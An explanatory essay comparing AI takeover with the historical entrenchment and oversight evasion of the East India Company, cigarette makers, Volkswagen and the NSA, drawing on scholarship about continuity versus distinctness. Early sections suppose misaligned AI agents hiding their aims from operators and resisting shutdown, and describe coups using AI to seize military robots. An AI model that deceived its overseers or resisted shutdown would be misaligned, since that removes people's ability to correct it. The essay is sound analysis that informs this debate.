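# Is AI takeover a new kind of danger, or more of what powerful organisations already do?

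## What is being compared, and what would a difference in kind be?

Some researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) fear that people could permanently lose control of their own societies, either to AI systems or to a few people who command them. Powerful companies and governments have long done something similar by making themselves hard to remove, living off people who could not refuse, and escaping the courts, regulators and voters meant to check them. The continuity view holds that AI-driven loss of control differs only in degree from what human organisations already do, while the distinctness view holds that it differs in kind because it removes a limit that held in every earlier case.

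The dispute matters for policy. If the continuity view is right, competition law, elections and whistleblower protections are roughly the right tools but need strengthening. If it is wrong, people who rely on those tools may find out too late that they no longer work.

### Three ways to lose control

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over society's important decisions against the will of the people who built or govern them, and people cannot regain it. The systems would be AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by acting on computers or in the world. They would also be misaligned, meaning that their aims differ from those of the people they should serve. For example, agents that run a country's payment networks and power grid might hide from their operators that they are pursuing a different aim. If the operators tried to switch them off, the agents would keep running, because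 every backup runs on copies of the same agents.

Nobody has seen an AI takeover happen. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties that such a takeover would draw on, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" because there are warning signs, but mostly from artificial test settings. This grade describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. The models they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grade doesn't account for newer ones.

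In an AI-enabled power grab, a person or small group seizes power over everyone else using AI that obeys them. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* describes one route, in which a faction with exclusive access to AI that is very good at hacking uses it to take over the robots and autonomous weapons that the state's military has deployed. Controlling a fraction of the forces might be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening. A summary of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, lists the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try.

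In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step because AI replaces them at work, in government and in culture, without a rebellion, a coup or any other planned seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a state that lives mainly off taxes on AI profits instead of on its citizens' labour, and so has little incentive to keep representing them.

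Real events could fall between these scenarios. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of informal notes posted online, places them on a grid with two continuous axes. One runs from humans ending up with power to AI systems ending up with it, and the other runs from deliberate power-seeking to outcomes that nobody planned. A president who leaves more and more decisions to an obedient AI system could move from one corner of the grid to another.

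The common phrase "loss of control" is also ambiguous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it both to people passively ceding control and to AI systems actively undermining it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a narrower definition from the International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A successful power grab falls outside that definition because somebody controls the AI, though everyone else might find it hard to tell the difference.

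### Power, and who loses it

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, draw on the sociologist Max Weber to define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Power concentration occurs when a shrinking number of actors holds a growing share of economic, political or military power. An AI takeover need not concentrate power, because power could be spread widely among many AI systems, with no human holding any.

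Most complaints against powerful organisations concern three kinds of conduct. Entrenchment means using power to make that power hard to remove, as when a government rewrites the election rules in its own favour. Exploitation means taking people's work or resources on terms they would refuse if they could. Evading oversight means preventing outsiders or superiors from seeing what an actor does, or from stopping or correcting it, as when a manufacturer hides its test results from a regulator.

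Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, shows that the assumption that people lose whatever power AI gains confuses two meanings of "power". Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, while power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Illegitimate power-over always involves a loss for the person under it, but one person can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who discovers a cure for cancer gains power-to through wealth, and the patients who recover gain power-to as well. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns power-to. Money, energy and computers help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. That argument alone does not imply that people will lose power.

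Further premises can close the gap, and which ones are needed depends on the loss in question. Bales distinguishes domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people lose the ability to build decent everyday lives; and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. These losses need not occur together. An AI system might pay people for their labour, and the employees could end up better able to live as they like. AI systems might also take most of the galaxy but leave people in charge of Earth, which would disenfranchise humanity on the largest scale while daily life went on much as before. Bales expects severe incapacitation mainly if some systems have goals with no limit in time or scale, so that every extra piece of land or unit of energy would help achieve them.

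Force is also not obviously an AI system's best option. It invites retaliation, and people could ally with rival AI systems, so trade may work better. AI systems have a motive to rule people only within what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where they are capable enough to overpower people but still stand to gain from human work or have reason to fear human resistance. Above that zone, the motive to control people weakens, but so does one reason to keep them unharmed. A system can ruin people without ruling them, by taking the resources they live on.

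Bales defines takeover as involving a loss of human power. On the broader definition given earlier, people always lose their say over society's important decisions, but their health, wealth and freedom in daily life could rise or fall. Kulveit and colleagues also allow for people to fare well or badly in their own scenario. In what they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich while their share of economic influence shrinks, and in absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. It also matters who held power before. Bales says in a note that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democratic public losing it. The dictator's subjects had little say to lose, and could conceivably gain power from a takeover.

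Bales considers the arguments for the radical outcomes speculative and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. But the distinctions hold however likely those outcomes are, and they make it harder to say without qualification whether a takeover would be worse than rule by people.

### Four claims under one name

"This is just more of what powerful organisations do" can mean at least four things.

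1. The same-causes claim: whatever drives AI-driven loss of control also drives the misconduct of companies and states. Competition is the usual suspect.
2. The no-worse claim: people would be no worse off than they have been, or could be, under human organisations.
3. The same-remedies claim: the laws, audits, elections and rivalries that restrain companies and governments will restrain AI too.
4. The urgency claim: existing organisations are the more pressing danger and deserve attention first.

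People who hold one of these claims often hold the others, but none of them implies another. An economist who accepts only the same-causes claim might think that competition pushes AI agents to cut corners exactly as it pushes mining companies, but still expect the result with AI to be permanent, beyond the reach of any court, and sooner than anything the mining companies will do.

Someone with a low opinion of human rulers might accept only the no-worse claim. They would agree that AI systems acquire their aims in a way no company does, that fines and elections will not restrain them, and that the danger is near, but they would think permanent rule by a machine no worse than permanent rule by a tyrant. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* leans towards part of this view, in that its author does not find it obvious that power concentrated in human hands is better than power concentrated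 in AI systems.

The claim that the same remedies would work can also be true on its own. A firebreak stops a fire whether lightning or a cigarette started it. Likewise, licensing and outside inspection might contain AI systems even if their aims arise in an entirely new way and their escape would be worse and more imminent than any corporate crime.

Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. A reader could conclude from these figures that work on existing institutions is more urgent because an AI takeover seems unlikely or far off, even while accepting that a takeover would have new causes, worse effects and no known cure. Hadshar draws the opposite lesson, using the figures as background to a warning about what AI could add.

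The no-worse claim and the urgency claim are not directly relevant to whether the danger is new in kind. Drowning and poisoning, for example, differ in kind but are equally fatal. Both sides often overlook this, when one cites the harm that companies do today as proof that AI poses no separate problem, or the other cites the horror of a takeover as proof that it does.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, said about AI risk between 2018 and early 2026. On existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival, eight speakers argued that AI systems are tools with no will of their own, so any danger to civilisation comes from the people who use them. The study classes that argument as optimistic. Among the pessimistic arguments, seven speakers also started from human actors,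 warning that AI concentrated in a few hands would allow authoritarian control, possibly permanently. Twelve speakers argued that the danger comes from the AI itself, as a misaligned system far more capable than people.

Both camps therefore worry about human misuse, but they disagree about whether this worry replaces the worry about AI systems or adds to it. The optimists' premise is not enough to justify their reassurance, because a danger that begins with people can still end in permanent tyranny, as the seven pessimists feared. About two-thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk concerned causes or forecasts, and only 11% concerned values, which suggests that evidence could in principle shift them. However, the speakers were all guests of one host, and the figures are shares of arguments rather than people, so they are a poor guide to how common each opinion is among experts.

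### Three tests for a difference in kind

The claim that AI takeover is a different kind of danger has to rest on more than its seeming new. There are three ways to test the claim, and AI-driven loss of control could pass one test and fail another.

To pass the new-cause test, AI takeover must arise from a mechanism that produced none of the earlier harms. Training is the obvious candidate. Developers shape an AI system's behaviour with examples and rewards rather than writing out its aims line by line, so it can end up with aims nobody chose. But a company or a state can be a group agent, an organisation with aims and decisions of its own, and it too may drift towards aims that none of its members hold. Whether training counts as a new cause depends on how similar these two processes are.

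Under the removed-limit test, AI takeover differs in kind if something that restrained every earlier organisation would not restrain AI, or a ruler equipped with it. Stead and Hobbs list several candidates. Heads of state have needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. Ordinary people have had bargaining power because somebody needed their labour or military service. Rivals have mounted challenges, and leaders have died. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise the need for people in general. They argue that even murderous regimes depended on human participation, so people kept some influence and systems that failed to support basic needs eventually collapsed. The test is demanding because AI does not meet it if even one past regime lasted without the limit, or if AI would only weaken the limit.

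The failed-remedy test concerns what people can do once a harm has begun. The correction lag is the time between the start of the harm and the moment somebody effectively stops it. A remedy with a lag of thirty years still counts as working if the harm is eventually stopped and mostly repaired, even if the damage in the meantime is terrible. But it would be useless against a harm that becomes irreversible after two years. So an unchanged remedy can fail on AI if the harm becomes irreversible before the correction lag ends.

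The choice of definition can also settle the question before we apply any test. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and conclude that the potential for loss of control has existed for a long time. Under a definition this broad, it plainly has, since anyone whom a bureaucracy has stopped from reaching a goal has lost some control. But they add that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. In a takeover, nearly everyone would lose control at the highest level, and the long history of smaller losses does not show whether that has happened before.

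A difference in degree can produce a difference in kind if there is a threshold somewhere along the scale. An open pan holds water as it warms from 20 degrees to 99, but at 100 degrees, at sea level, the water boils and the pan cannot hold the steam, though the flame is the same throughout. A defender of the continuity view may reply that AI would change things only by degree. Organisations already act fast, and AI would act faster. Rulers already manage with fewer soldiers and clerks than they once did, and AI would let them manage with fewer still. The distinctness view can accept all of this, because such changes could still cross a threshold and remove an existing limit. It does not require a difference with no intermediate cases, like the one between odd and even numbers.

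The boiling-water analogy doesn't by itself establish the distinctness view, because most warming crosses no threshold. Water at 60 degrees is just hotter than water at 20. Defenders of the view have to say what the boiling point is. The leading candidate depends on how much of a ruler's or a company's work requires willing people. When that share is between nine-tenths and one-half, those people can still strike, leak or refuse, so whoever is in charge must bargain with them. Near zero, they may have nothing left to withhold. There is a threshold if their leverage collapses at some point as the share falls. If their leverage shrinks in proportion to the share, there may be no threshold, which would make the continuity view considerably stronger.

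## How have powerful organisations entrenched themselves and escaped oversight?

To judge whether AI would remove a limit that held in every earlier case, we need to know what those limits were. Historians, courts and official inquiries have documented four cases, spanning 250 years, in unusual detail: a trading company that came to rule much of India, the American cigarette industry, a German carmaker and a US intelligence agency. In all four, outsiders suffered most of the harm, and the people responsible for oversight either could not see what was happening or had reasons not to look.

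### The East India Company

The East India Company began in 1600 as a London trading firm with a royal charter that gave it a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade with the East and the right to wage war. It aimed to make money for its shareholders, and for a century and a half it did so mostly by trading. In 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam, whom the Company's troops had defeated, signed over the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The historian William Dalrymple, in Open Magazine's *The First Predator*, calls this an "act of involuntary privatisation". The emperor had to dismiss his revenue officials, and the Company's traders replaced them. Within a few years, 250 clerks and 20,000 locally recruited soldiers effectively ruled Bengal.

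The East India Company used taxes to pay for soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By 1803 it had an army of about 260,000 men, twice the size of Britain's. In London it relied on Parliament. When MPs had to decide whether the tax rights belonged to the Company or to the Crown, they chose the Company. Nearly a quarter of them held its stock, which would have plummeted if the Crown had taken the rights. Men who had made fortunes in India also came home and bought seats in the House of Commons. Until Parliament intervened in 1773, according to The Victorian Web, shareholders' meetings made the decisions about Britain's territories in the East, so only the Company's investors could vote on how Bengal was governed.

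Crops failed in Bengal in 1768 and 1769. Drought caused the shortage, but the East India Company made it worse. In January 1770 John Cartier, a senior official, proposed cutting the land tax by about 7% in the affected districts, then dropped the idea ten days later because the revenue was still coming in. The Company's council later raised the tax by 10% to meet its target. The Company also bought up rice for the army, while some of its employees cornered local grain markets.

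Nobody counted the dead, but the Company's directors put them at about ten million, a third of the population, and many histories repeat that figure. The historian Rajat Datta estimates about 1.2 million. The demographer Tim Dyson finds ten million barely credible, because the province had no reliable population data and many people who vanished from their villages had moved elsewhere. It is also unclear how many of the dead would have survived under a different tax collector.

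The first real check came from the Company's own finances. Land revenue fell short after the famine, and in 1772 the Company ran out of money and asked the government for a bailout. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* recounts that parliamentary committees had by then severely criticised its conduct. The prime minister, Lord North, called its directors "incapable of governing" their territory, but the laws of 1773 left them in charge of it. The Company got its loan, recognised the British state's ultimate authority, and leased back political control for £40,000 every two years. In 1784 another law created a Board of Control, made up of six government appointees who monitored and directed the Company's policies.

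The Company kept governing under this supervision until 1857, when Indian soldiers in its Bengal army mutinied and set off a rebellion across northern India. The Crown took over the following year. The correction lag was therefore 19 years if the Board of Control counts as an effective stop, and 93 years if only the end of Company rule does. Both changes restored oversight from Westminster's point of view, but neither gave Indians any control over their own government, which they did not gain until 1947.

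### The American cigarette makers

In 1953 the presidents of five American cigarette companies met to plan a response to growing public fear that smoking caused cancer, and they jointly hired a public relations firm. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), they agreed from the start that no company would seek an advantage by suggesting that its brand was less risky than the others. This agreement removed a check that competition normally provides, since each company otherwise had a reason to tell smokers how dangerous its rivals' cigarettes were.

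On January 4, 1954, the tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement, *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, in newspapers across the country. In it they claimed that nobody had proved smoking causes lung cancer and that more research was needed, a position they held for more than forty years. They also founded a research committee. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* traces the idea to the public relations man John W. Hill, who persuaded the executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. Genuine studies could keep a controversy going, and the committee also paid for "special projects" to produce favourable results and expert witnesses for lawsuits.

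Within the tobacco companies, there was little dispute that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive. Staff acknowledged both in internal documents and designed cigarettes to sustain the addiction. They also knew that low-tar cigarettes did not help, because smokers who got less nicotine took more puffs, inhaled more deeply or covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, and so took in more tar than advertised. For some time the companies understood this better than regulators did, while they sold low-tar brands to people worried about their health. Employees and lawyers destroyed documents that might have exposed all this.

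Organisations have also used friendly agreements with governments to avoid oversight. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large British tobacco company, which shows that the industry knew its voluntary codes on marketing and pack labels were ineffective. The industry promoted them anyway, partly to prevent binding rules.

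*Thank You for NOT Smoking* (Viale, 2014) reports that smoking killed more than 20 million Americans in the fifty years after the Surgeon General's 1964 warning, including almost 2.5 million nonsmokers. The total includes many people who would have smoked even if the tobacco companies had been honest. But if the companies' deception caused even one in twenty of these deaths, it killed a million people.

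The campaign broke down in stages. In 1994, researchers and reporters received internal papers that a paralegal had copied. Liggett, the smallest of the big manufacturers, admitted that smoking causes cancer and helped the state and federal governments against the other companies. Most states settled with the industry in 1998, and the federal government sued in 1999. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler found in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006) that the companies had run a racketeering enterprise and had deceived the public in most of the ways the government alleged. They were still making misleading statements at the time of the trial.

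The judgment came 52 years after the *Frank Statement*, and its penalties were light. An appeals court had already ruled that the government could not use this law to make the companies hand over past profits, and the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* described the result as largely a moral victory. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections, including signs in shops. The companies fought the signs for 16 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al*, and the signs went up in October 2023, almost 70 years after the *Frank Statement*.

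### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's engineers set out in 2006 to design a diesel engine for the American market. They found they could not meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides with a car that enough people would buy, so they decided to cheat on the test. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* explains that regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published standard sequence of speeds. The engineers wrote software that recognised the sequence and turned the emissions controls fully on. On the road, the software turned them down, and the car emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that the standards allowed.

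Some people inside Volkswagen's project objected to software that ran cars in a different mode during tests, but a manager authorised it anyway, according to the charging documents and the statement of facts filed with the court. Around 2012 parts began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that running too often in test mode was straining them. They explained the software to two senior colleagues, who allegedly encouraged them to keep hiding it. By 2014 the engineers had improved the software so that cars started in road mode and switched only when they detected a test, partly from the angle of the steering wheel. Volkswagen installed the change in cars already on the road and told owners and regulators that it would fix durability and emissions problems.

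Volkswagen's scheme failed because researchers measured its cars' exhaust on the road. West Virginia University published the results in March 2014, and they did not match the laboratory figures. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the tests. Regulators in California and Washington asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions for over 18 months, while its staff blamed the mismatch on innocent technical faults. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had put the software in 11 million cars worldwide since 2008, as Davies reported in *Study* (2017).

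Researchers cited by MIT News estimate that the excess emissions up to 2015 from affected cars sold in Germany alone will cause 1,200 early deaths across Europe. The United States had far fewer affected cars, about 590,000, and *Public Health Impact and Economic Costs of Volkswagen's Lack of Compliance* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) estimates 5 to 50 premature deaths from one year of driving them. Both figures come from models of how pollution affects health, because no one can trace a particular death to a particular car.

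Volkswagen's American settlements and penalties came to about $20 billion. The correction lag for the cars was about seven years, but courts are still deciding which people were responsible. A German court convicted four former managers and engineers in May 2025, but cash.ch's *Dritter Prozess im VW-Dieselskandal mit fünf Angeklagten* reports that they appealed and regard themselves as scapegoats. The former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, denies criminal responsibility, and the court has suspended his case because of his health. In November 2026, when another fraud trial was restarting, Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* (2026) still described the question of responsibility as open.

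### The bulk collection of American phone records

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA wanted to find unknown terrorists by tracing the contacts of known ones. Analysts could trace contacts up to three steps from a suspicious number. If every number had 75 contacts and none overlapped, the third step alone would include 75 × 75 × 75, or more than 420,000, numbers.

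A secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, oversaw the NSA's phone records programme. From May 2006 it approved the programme under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The court accepted that nearly everyone's phone records were relevant because the useful ones were among them. The public could read the law but could not know that judges interpreted it this way. The court heard only the government's side and depended on the NSA to describe its own conduct. In 2009 the judges learned that this description had been wrong. The NSA had been checking new records every day against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the court's standard of suspicion.

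In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false, but secrecy rules kept him from telling the public. Three months later Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, gave documents to reporters, and the *Guardian* published a court order that required part of the phone company Verizon to hand over all its call records daily.

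Seven years before Snowden's leak, in May 2006, *USA Today* revealed that phone companies were supplying records to the NSA and that one of them, Qwest, had refused. The collection continued. People who wanted to sue struggled to show that the NSA had their records. Snowden's leak proved that the NSA was collecting Verizon's records, which allowed the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, to show that its own were included. In May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 of the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme. Congress banned this kind of bulk collection the next month, and the NSA stopped in November, 14 years after it had begun.

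The harm is harder to quantify than that of a famine. The government held the calling records of many millions of people whom nobody suspected of anything. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. It is also less clear that the NSA escaped oversight than that the organisations in the other cases did. Many judges approved the programme, and Congress extended section 215 more than once, although some members who voted did not understand what the government was using it for.

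| Case | Aim | How it entrenched itself or escaped oversight | Harm | Who or what ended it | Correction lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | Profit from trade, then from taxes | Private army; MPs who owned its stock; bought seats in Parliament | Part of the blame for a famine that killed from about 1 million to 10 million people | Insolvency and Parliament, then a mutiny by its own soldiers | 19 years to government control (1765–1784); 93 years to the end of its rule (1858) |
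| American cigarette makers | Keep selling cigarettes | Agreement not to compete on safety; funded doubt; destroyed documents | An unknown share of over 20 million US deaths from smoking | Leaked papers, a rival that broke ranks, state and federal lawsuits | 52 years (1954–2006) |
| Volkswagen | Sell diesel cars that could not meet US limits | Software that recognised the test; false explanations to regulators | 11 million cars; an estimated 1,200 early deaths in Europe from those sold in Germany | University researchers, then regulators | About 7 years (2008–2015) |
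| NSA phone records | Find unknown terrorists | Secret court rulings; misleading descriptions to judges and the public | Call records of many millions of people, for little known benefit | A contractor, reporters, an appeals court and Congress | 14 years (2001–2015) |

Volkswagen's lag is the shortest, probably because outsiders could check its claims without its help. They needed a car, a road and a portable device to measure emissions. The company's settlement now requires it to test its cars with the same type of device. The proof against the cigarette makers and the NSA was in their own files, so exposing it took leaks and lawsuits.

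### Michels's iron law

The sociologist Robert Michels offered an explanation for such cases that does not depend on unusually greedy or secretive people. His *Political Parties* (1911) argues that every large organisation ends up under the control of a few leaders who run it partly for themselves, which he called the iron law of oligarchy. His main evidence came from Europe's socialist parties, above all the German Social Democrats. These parties existed to fight for equality and democracy, so Michels thought that if they could not avoid rule by a few, no organisation could.

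The argument is that thousands of members cannot meet for every decision, so they appoint delegates and pay full-time officials. The officials learn how to negotiate, draft rules and handle money, and soon they know far more about the organisation than the members do. They also control the party's newspapers, its funds and the agenda of its meetings. Most members are busy, and many are grateful that someone else is doing the work. The leaders can defeat occasional challengers or give them jobs.

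By this stage the leaders have something to lose. A party official who used to work in a factory now has a salary and a position, and would have to go back to the factory if the party collapsed or the members elected someone else. So officials grow cautious and start to treat the organisation's survival as the goal, even when that conflicts with its original purpose. Michels thought this would happen even to sincere leaders.

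Company law can make leaders even safer than Michels's officials, who had to keep winning elections, even if they had most of the advantages. Michelotti (2025), in *Concentration of Power in the Broligarch Era*, points out that Mark Zuckerberg holds over 60% of the votes at Meta through a special class of shares, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him.

The best-known counterexample to Michels's argument is the International Typographical Union, which represented American printers. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes how its two lasting internal parties competed in regular elections and members repeatedly voted their leaders out. The study attributes this to unusual conditions. Printers spent much of their free time together, so they could organise without the union's leaders. Local branches had a lot of independence. Printers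 also earned good wages, so a defeated leader could return to the trade without losing much income or status. This weakened the fear of losing office, which is central to Michels's argument.

The union shows that Michels's law has exceptions. But because the conditions behind this one were so rare, it also suggests that he was right about most organisations. Lipset and his colleagues had looked for an exception because exceptions were hard to find.

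A bigger difficulty in applying Michels to the four cases is that he explains how leaders come to dominate members, and most of the victims were not members of the organisations that harmed them. Bengali farmers had no vote in the East India Company, smokers were customers, and the people who breathed Volkswagen's exhaust were not even customers. Even if every shareholder had voted on every decision, a cigarette company might have run the same campaign, because the shareholders profited from it too. Michels's law helps to explain why the people inside an organisation so rarely stop its leaders. Outside overseers have to protect everyone else, and they belong to organisations with leaders of their own, as did the MPs who held East India Company stock.

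### Who went along, and who stopped it

All four organisations needed many people to cooperate, but the number who had to know what they were taking part in varied widely. Everyone in Bengal could see who was collecting the taxes, and the Company didn't need secrecy there as long as it could keep paying its soldiers. At Volkswagen, the workers who built the cars and the dealers who sold them didn't have to know about the software. The German criminal cases over it involve about 35 defendants, which may give a rough idea of how few people knew at a company with hundreds of thousands of employees.

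Anyone whose work an organisation needs can stop working, as the East India Company's soldiers did in 1857, but only people who know a secret can reveal it. An organisation that keeps its secrets within a small group therefore has fewer potential leakers, even if it still needs thousands of workers.

Cooperation was also fairly easy to get. The Company paid its soldiers, and the cigarette makers paid their scientists and lawyers. Most of the phone companies complied with the NSA, and the programme continued without Qwest, which refused. So an organisation's need for people's cooperation is at best a weak restraint while most of them are content and each objector can be replaced. It becomes a strong restraint when many refuse at once, or when one of them leaks documents.

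None of these organisations stopped until somebody with different interests forced it to. Liggett wanted to get out of lawsuits that threatened to ruin it. The researchers in West Virginia had no stake in Volkswagen's sales. The appeals court that ruled on the collection of phone records had not spent nine years approving it in secret, as the surveillance court had. Exposure alone was often not enough, as the *USA Today* report showed. Scientists had published strong evidence against cigarettes before the companies' campaign began. Ending the conduct took somebody with the power to impose a penalty or change the law, sometimes decades later.

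Even then, most of the organisations survived. Volkswagen is still one of the world's largest carmakers, the big cigarette companies still sell cigarettes, and the NSA kept many of its other programmes. Of the four, only the East India Company is gone, and the British state inherited its power over India.

### The cases that nobody exposed

We mainly know about the powerful organisations that got caught, so we can't use famous scandals to estimate how often misconduct comes to light.

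The cigarette scandal could easily have stayed out of the history books. Without the leaked papers and the documents that courts forced the companies to produce, their campaign might have looked like an honest, if stubborn, disagreement about science. The companies also destroyed documents, and nobody knows what was in them.

The same problem makes the correction lags look too short, because some of the slowest corrections have yet to happen. If a company began hiding something in 1990 and the truth comes out in 2040, the lag will be fifty years, but the case cannot appear in any table made in 2026. Researchers can try to estimate how much fraud goes undetected, but they learn little from this about the kinds of secrets nobody has thought to look for.

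The four cases also create a bias in the other direction, because they became famous for being so bad, and most companies and government agencies do nothing comparable. After the Volkswagen scandal, Britain's Department for Transport tested 37 popular diesel models from various manufacturers. It found no sign that other companies were using software like Volkswagen's, although the cars typically emitted several times as much pollution on the road as the laboratory limits allowed. Testing the wider industry therefore revealed less fraud, but more pollution, than the scandal would have suggested. Some carmakers later faced lawsuits, and in July 2026 a British court ruled largely in the manufacturers' favour, according to ntv's *Britische Justiz entscheidet größtenteils zugunsten der Autobauern* (2026).

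Powerful organisations can also influence how people remember them. Dalrymple, in Open Magazine, compares two paintings of the British in India. One shows the Mughal emperor Shah Alam on a throne, handing over the tax rights in a grand ceremony. The handover actually took place privately in the tent of Robert Clive, the East India Company's governor, and the throne was Clive's armchair on top of a dining table. The other painting hangs in Parliament. The committee that chose it left out the handover and picked an ambassador's polite visit 150 years earlier.

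Any undiscovered cases matter to the distinctness view, because the limit that supposedly held before AI may have failed in some of them. But an organisation is unlikely to have taken permanent control of a whole society without anyone noticing. The hidden cases are more likely to involve things like falsified tests and secret surveillance. A dictatorship is usually obvious to the people who live under it, so historians can list the world's regimes and see how long they lasted without relying on leaks.

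That list has a gap too, because it can show how long a regime lasted only after the regime has fallen. Michelotti concludes from the collapse of the colonial companies and the break-up of America's early industrial giants that "power is never permanent". That may be true, but we don't yet know how long those who still hold power will keep it. For example, the Ford family still controls about 40% of the votes in the car company Henry Ford founded in 1903, with less than 2% of its stock.

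## Why do some say we already live with artificial agents of this kind?

The East India Company kept seeking profit long after the merchants who founded it in 1600 had died, and it eventually taxed Bengal. Several writers conclude from organisations like this that humanity built powerful artificial agents centuries before computers, and that AI is only the latest of them. They disagree about what AI has in common with the earlier agents and whether the similarity is reassuring.

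### Machines made of people

In the seventeenth century the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described the state as an artificial man. Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, takes this description almost literally. He argues that modern states and companies are artificial agents that people built to overcome their own limits, and that these agents now have powers no person has. He defines agency as the ability to act in the world, which doesn't require a mind. A thermostat, for example, has no mind but can turn on the heating. A group agent can also act against the wishes of people inside it. A government may keep repaying a loan that all of its present ministers opposed, because the debt belongs to the state and not to them.

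Runciman thinks the most machine-like thing about modern states and companies is that they can work regardless of who staffs them and where. They follow blueprints that people can copy almost anywhere. Denmark and South Korea, for example, have very different histories, but both run modern states and both are rich. He doesn't count ancient Rome as a robot, despite its power, because nobody could easily have reproduced it somewhere else.

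Futurists use "the Singularity" for a coming moment when AI transforms what it is like to be human. Runciman replies that something comparable has already happened, which he calls the First Singularity. Economies that had barely grown for thousands of years took off within two centuries, and life expectancy more than doubled. He credits modern states and companies with making this possible. They also brought global wars and colonial exploitation, and they have the weapons to kill everyone. So people have already entrusted their fate to powerful things that they made and do not fully control, and most people live longer and richer lives as a result.

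This is a good argument against anyone who finds it absurd that people could lose control to something they built, but it is less reassuring. Runciman concedes in his introduction that states and companies have so far been unable to escape entirely from their human origins and make-up, and that thinking machines may change this. If the First Singularity went tolerably well because states and companies are made of people, we can learn little from it about machines that are not.

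A defender of the continuity view could answer that being made of people did little to restrain these organisations. The East India Company's clerks kept collecting the land tax during a famine. But the Company also lost India after its own soldiers mutinied, and a company that did not depend on soldiers could not have lost it that way. Runciman's concession therefore comes close to the distinctness view's central claim. He fears that states, companies and AI systems may cooperate with one another and leave people out, since they could have more in common with one another than with us.

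### Fear of AI as fear of capitalism

Elon Musk, who runs several technology companies, once described an AI system designed to pick strawberries. As it redesigns itself to pick more of them, it destroys civilisation and covers the whole Earth in strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) suggests that technologists take this story seriously because they already work for companies that resemble the AI. Every tech start-up, he says, would like to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors.

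Chiang argues that the strawberry picker lacks insight. It can solve problems that no human could, but it never considers whether its plan is a good idea, as nearly every adult has done. Chiang used to find this combination odd. Then he realised that machines without insight already surround us, and "we just call them corporations". He accepts that people run companies and are presumably capable of insight, but he says capitalism does not reward them for using it.

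Chiang concludes that the fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is sincere but does not reflect a real threat. He thinks billionaires like Musk and Bill Gates assume that such a system would stop at nothing because that was their own attitude in business. Chiang is far more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon. In a later interview, quoted in downes.ca's *Ted Chiang*, he said that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism.

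The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He agrees that companies resemble the AI systems people fear. He calls both non-human optimisers, which relentlessly pursue one target and ignore whatever else people value. The people at Facebook know that offline friendships matter, but the company has no incentive to act on this.

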